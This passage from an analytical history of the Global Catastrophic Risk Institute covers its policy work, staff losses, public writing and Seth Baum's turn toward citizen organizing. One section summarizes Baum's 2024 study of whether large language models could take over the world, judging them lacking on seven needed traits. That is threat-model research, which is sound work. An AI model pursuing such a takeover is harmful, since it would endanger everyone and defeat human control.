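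The field is small. It produced about 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, and some of those mention the risks only in passing. AI is the subject of the most documents, with climate change close behind, so GCRI's donors were pushing it toward the field's most studied subject. A small group of authors wrote many of the articles, and most of the research comes from the United States and Britain. Even a tiny institute can be visible in a field this small. GCRI's five scholarly publications in 2022, including a book review and a chapter, would equal about 3 percent of a typical year's total.

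Jehn and colleagues name GCRI alongside FHI, FLI and CSER as examples of institutes that grew out of the field's early ideas. They also mention Baum's research on natural catastrophes in their account of how the field's thinking has changed. Early researchers tended to assess each danger separately, an approach that Jehn and colleagues consider most clearly expressed in *The Precipice*. Later critics wanted more attention to what makes societies vulnerable and how different dangers interact. Baum questioned the idea of a purely "natural" catastrophe and argued that earlier theoretical work had understated the risk from threats such as volcanic eruptions and asteroids. Other scholars' use of his argument to explain a dispute in the field is better evidence of influence than a count of papers.

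Five of the nine reviewers worked at CSER or at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Their expertise helped them recognize irrelevant papers, but people from two of the field's institutes were also helping to decide which papers belonged in the field.

Their search may also have accidentally favored some institutes. It covered the full text of a document wherever OpenAlex had it, so a paper by GCRI staff on any subject could match just because it gave the institute's name, which includes "global catastrophic risk". The same applies to CSER, whose name includes "existential risk", but not to FHI or MIRI. Removing irrelevant clusters would correct some of this, though probably not for a paper on AI or climate change that otherwise resembled the rest of its cluster.

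An institute can publish many documents and have few readers. Bibliographic coupling compares the works that papers cite, and a paper can share dozens of references with the rest of the field without ever being cited. A count of documents favors authors who publish often, though the author of one widely read book may have done more to change how people think. GCRI most wanted to reach officials who might cite its work in government and international documents, and a search of scholarly literature will miss many of them.

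## Policy work, the loss of staff and a new approach to politics, up to 2026

GCRI had more contact with officials than a search of journals would suggest, but it is much harder to find a decision that this contact changed.

### Talks, grants and advice to government

In April 2014 Baum spoke about nuclear winter and the search for safer deterrence at a meeting the United States hosted for experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers. Eleven months later, his column on the subject angered specialists in biological weapons. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) also lists talks at UN meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2014 and 2015, though a campaign group, People for Nuclear Disarmament, hosted both sessions. The US National Academies invited him to a workshop on rare events in 2021, and NASA's planetary defense office had him speak in 2022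 about the global effects of an asteroid strike.

Baum's most prominent talk was on the risk of nuclear war, at a December 2014 conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, hosted by Austria's foreign ministry. In February he posted a correction because, "to my embarrassment", he had given the wrong numbers for his own research on the chance of an accidental war between Russia and the United States, as he wrote in the log on his website (Baum (2026), in *Updates*). Austria ended the conference with a pledge to work toward a legal ban on nuclear weapons, which Baum supported in a Bulletin column, and in 2017 most of the world's governments adopted a treaty banning them. Nothing connects his talk to the treaty, whose supporters relied mainly on what nuclear explosions do to people, while he had discussed how likely a war was.

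Between 2013 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security funded four GCRI research projects, worth $185,000 in all. Three were about catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, and the fourth was about authentication failures in computer infrastructure. Officials presumably found the research on emerging technologies useful, since they extended it twice, but Baum doesn't record what they did with the results.

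In August 2023 the sponsors of a US bill, the Health Impacts of Nuclear War Act, quoted Baum in support of it in their announcement. He had just published a paper with Andreas Vilhelmsson urging public health professionals to address the threat of nuclear winter. The quotation doesn't show that he helped write the bill.

Barrett's work on AI standards is GCRI's best claim to have affected policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was writing a framework to help organizations manage the risks of AI. Barrett wanted it to deal properly with catastrophic risks, and he began contacting NIST about it in early 2021 with money from Gordon Irlam. According to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), this went well enough to attract further funding, and Barrett continued the work through the two Berkeley organizations where he also had posts.

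NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It advises organizations to stop developing or deploying an AI system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Barrett had asked for this kind of language, but NIST counted more than 240 contributing organizations, and the finished text doesn't show who was responsible for which sentence. The framework is also voluntary. GCRI can fairly take credit for starting Barrett's effort, which others then funded and housed.

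Baum and Owe joined a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that was drafting a standard on how organizations should govern their AI. They pressed for the standard to cover catastrophic risks, the environment and nonhumans. GCRI also answered a White House request for comments on the national plan for AI research. It described what it had asked for in both cases, but named no change that either effort had produced.

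GCRI was unsure how much it should tell officials about AGI. Governments develop AI as well as regulate it, so a warning might lead one of them to start its own AGI program without adequate safety standards. In 2021 GCRI interviewed people with relevant knowledge and concluded that it had "not yet adequately resolved this issue". Its surveys of AGI projects carry the same risk. The 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries, and an official who reads that might decide to regulate or compete with them.

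In his log, Baum quotes admirers of the first survey, one of whom called it "by far the most comprehensive review I've seen", but he doesn't say whether any worked in government. Citations in documents from governments, the UN, the OECD or a policy institute such as RAND would be better evidence of official use. GCRI mentions no such citations in its annual reports for 2022 and 2024, although it doesn't set out to track them there.

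### From five staff to one

GCRI had five core staff in 2021: Baum, Barrett, de Neufville, Fitzgerald and Owe. De Neufville left that December and Owe a year later. By late 2024 Fitzgerald had also left, and only the founders, Baum and Barrett, remained. Barrett then took a job at the Department of Homeland Security, in the risk management center of its cybersecurity agency. He stayed on as a senior adviser to GCRI, but Baum was now the only core staff member.

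Baum had once had a "champion" in this department. Barrett, a GCRI co-founder, now worked there, though the job was to serve the department rather than GCRI.

In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum attributed the institute's small size partly to "a siloed environment more interested in targeted work on specific risks". GCRI's steadiest donor paid only for work on AI, which supports his explanation. But CSER also studies several risks together and had grown much larger, so the preference for single risks can't be the whole explanation. Baum also took full responsibility, writing that GCRI could have done a lot differently and that much of his work in 2024 consisted of things he should have done long before. He gave no details of the mistakes, so other small institutes can learn little from them.

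GCRI considered disbanding. Baum decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent institute that compares the risks and studies how they interact. People who work on only one risk can make another worse. Baum had studied one such case. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but keeping them ready for that purpose could make violent conflict more likely.

The shrinking staff affected GCRI's output, though not evenly. GCRI reported nine publications in both 2021 and 2022. A summary of its 2023 report on the website Live Forever Club mentions two papers. In 2024 the number rose to five, including a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists about the origin of COVID-19. Science and Deutsche Welle covered the survey, so a very small institute could still attract attention, at least when it had outside partners and a subject already in the news.

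FHI, which was richer and far better known than GCRI, closed on 16 April 2024, before GCRI lost Barrett. According to FHI, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. Because GCRI was not part of a university, it lacked a university's support, but no faculty could close it.

MIRI survived by changing its work. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book on the danger of such AI in 2025. A year before MIRI's announcement, Baum had also decided to put more effort into reaching the public, but MIRI had the staff and savings to do it on a large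 scale.

GCRI kept its mentoring program throughout this period. Since 2019 it has invited anyone interested in catastrophic risk to write in for advice, with what it called "practically no barrier to entry". In *Bio*, Baum counts over 300 students and professionals in seven years. The program was largest in 2021, when GCRI spoke with 81 people and made 44 introductions. In 2024 it spoke with 23 people and made 16 introductions.

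Some participants went on to work with GCRI, and eight of the twelve fellows it named in 2021 had taken part in that year's program. Four participants were due to present research at the Society for Risk Analysis that December. These results are modest, but they are easier to trace to GCRI than anything in the NIST framework. Little is known about what the other participants did later, and some would probably have entered the field anyway.

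### Public writing after 2022

In the annual report it published in January 2023, GCRI announced a shift toward "public scholarship", its term for research-based contributions to public and policy debate. The war in Ukraine, a summer of extreme weather and the collapse of FTX had all put catastrophic risk in the news, and GCRI saw very few people in the field explaining such events to the public. It expected some of the work to be unpleasant and to involve online harassment.

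The first results were commentaries on local issues that Baum knew from living in the area. He wrote in City Limits that New York's housing plans should address both affordability and climate change, and in the Jersey Journal that widening a stretch of turnpike would harm the environment even if people drove electric cars. Baum's *Publications* then lists no commentary between 9 January 2023 and 4 April 2025. GCRI had decided to speak to the public more while it was losing staff who could have helped.

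He resumed in April 2025 with four articles for a new website, gcri.org, and in October he launched two YouTube channels, one for GCRI and one for his own views. In his early videos, he asked whether climate change is a global catastrophic risk and whether the White House was right about bailouts for AI companies. In the first seven months of 2026, he wrote about wars in Iran and Ukraine, the effect of aircraft contrails on the climate, and peace. GCRI also gathered articles on peace from other experts.

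All the commentaries Baum lists from 2025 and 2026 appeared on GCRI's own site. His articles for the Bulletin and the BBC needed an editor's approval but reached those outlets' existing readers. On GCRI's site he can choose his own subject and length, but he has to find readers himself. He gives no audience figures for the site or the channels. Baum wrote all five of the commentaries that GCRI numbered in 2025 and eleven of the first sixteen in 2026.

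### Baum's view of AI risk

AI remained one of Baum's main subjects. In 2024 he published a paper in the journal Risk Analysis on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take over the world and kill everyone. He drew up seven characteristics that an AI system might need for a takeover and found that the models fell short on all seven. This finding applies to the models of 2024, which much more capable ones have since replaced. Baum wanted people to keep checking new models against his list.

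In April 2025 Baum was still skeptical, citing the "bags of heuristics" theory that a language model has learned many narrow rules of thumb instead of a general ability to reason. If that is right, good answers on familiar problems are weak evidence that a model could carry out something as varied and unfamiliar as a takeover. The theory is contested, and Baum acknowledged that experts disagreed sharply.

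Baum's April 2026 commentary, "AI risk and strategy, early 2026", found mixed progress over the previous year and proposed a strategy suited to what he called difficult political realities in the United States. In July he wrote about recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the American government's response. By then he judged an imminent AI takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty", and had other concerns about AI. This position is more guarded than MIRI's and less specific than his 2018 article for Project Syndicate, in which he put odds on an AGI catastrophe.

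### Experts and citizens

From April 2025 Baum spent much of his time on a series about democracy and catastrophic risk. One article criticizes the "abundance" movement, whose supporters think that too much procedure stops American governments from building things. Another discusses research finding that many Americans already regard the status quo as a catastrophe, which complicates efforts to warn them about a future one. A third proposes "democratic welfarism" as a successor to the New Deal and neoliberalism.

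He set out the central argument in July 2026, for the 250th anniversary of American independence. He wrote that the United States faces two fundamental threats, extreme catastrophe and the loss of democracy, and he had feared that the 2024 election and the Trump administration had increased both. But he traced many of the problems to around the 1970s, when Americans began to grow more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and corruption, and less inclined to take part in civic life or look to government for solutions.

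He then turned to his own profession. Experts on risk usually offer politically neutral advice straight to officials. This leaves citizens out, so they gain no practice in organizing and aren't ready to push back when officials go wrong. Baum concluded that experts should help citizens organize and campaign. Organized citizens would spread political power more widely. They could also help elect better politicians, press them to vote for better policies, and build the local groups needed to carry those policies out.

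This position is very different from Baum's view in 2015, when he thought much of the best work at the United Nations happened in private conversation. In 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, GCRI thought hard about party politics and decided that "nonpartisanship remains important". But the new position has older roots. Baum chaired a conference session on technocracy and democracy in 2012, and after Trump's first election he asked GCRI's supporters to talk to their friends and families.

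Baum's argument is weakest in its claim that experts contributed to the decline. American officials were taking private advice from experts well before the 1970s, including in decades when far more citizens belonged to unions and civic groups. Expert advice can therefore hardly be a main cause, and Baum says only that his career contributed "in some respects". The argument is stronger if the complaint is about lost opportunity, because an expert who spends ten years talking to officials has not spent that time building a group of citizens who will still be there when the officials change.

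PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, makes a similar case from experience. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with it but said she could not act without public support. This is weak evidence, since it is one politician's remark reported by a group that is asking for support, but it does illustrate the gap Baum has in mind.

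American law would also limit GCRI, because it is a project of a charity and charities may not support candidates for office. GCRI could help citizens campaign for a policy, but not elect the better politicians Baum hopes for.

Baum gives three examples of successful citizen action. In the 1980s, Americans across the country organized for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union, and he believes they helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan did move from confrontation to a 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. But Congress and the president never adopted the movement's main demand, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons to want an agreement. The movement probably made a deal easier for Reagan to accept, but no one can establish whether it prevented a war.

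On climate change, Baum writes that American advocates failed with a narrow insider strategy and succeeded once they involved the grassroots. He played a small part in the failed effort, urging the Senate in several newspapers in 2009 to pass a climate bill that it never voted on. He doesn't name the later success, but he most likely means the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in US history. Young activists helped put climate change high on the Democrats' agenda, but insiders were still needed, because the bill passed the Senate by a single vote after private bargaining with one reluctant senator. Grassroots support also didn't stop a new Congress from cutting back many of the law's clean energy subsidies in 2025.

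The most recent example, and the easiest to check, is opposition to data centers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a planned data center in a small Pennsylvania town. More than 1,800 people signed the petition, and the project did not go ahead. This fits Baum's old advice to start from what people already care about. The effect on catastrophic risk is less clear, because a company that loses one site can look for another. Baum thinks such opposition is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models. If he is right, it may slow the companies down, but the people who signed may have had no view on AI catastrophe and might stop campaigning if the company offered them cheaper electricity.

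Three successes are also little evidence of how often such campaigns fail. In June 2026 Baum took up the more useful comparison of how advocacy has fared historically with and without many citizens taking part.

Baum concedes one harmful case, the opposition to nuclear power, which he blames on mistaken beliefs about the risks of different energy sources. The case matters more to his argument than his brief mention suggests. He wants expertise to inform what citizens fight for, but opponents of nuclear power had plenty of experts available, including some on their own side, and many did not change their minds. When experts and citizens disagree, someone has to decide whose view should prevail. If the experts choose which campaigns deserve help, they keep much of the power that Baum wants them to share. One alternative is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot question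 experts before reaching a view, though an assembly builds less of the political power he seeks.

Austria shows how hard it is to get good campaigns without bad ones. In 1978 its voters narrowly refused to let the country's first nuclear power plant open. The same distrust of nuclear technology later helped make Austria a leader in the effort to ban nuclear weapons. In 2015 Baum praised the Austrian government's pledge against the weapons, and in another article later that year he urged Austria to lead the way on nuclear power.
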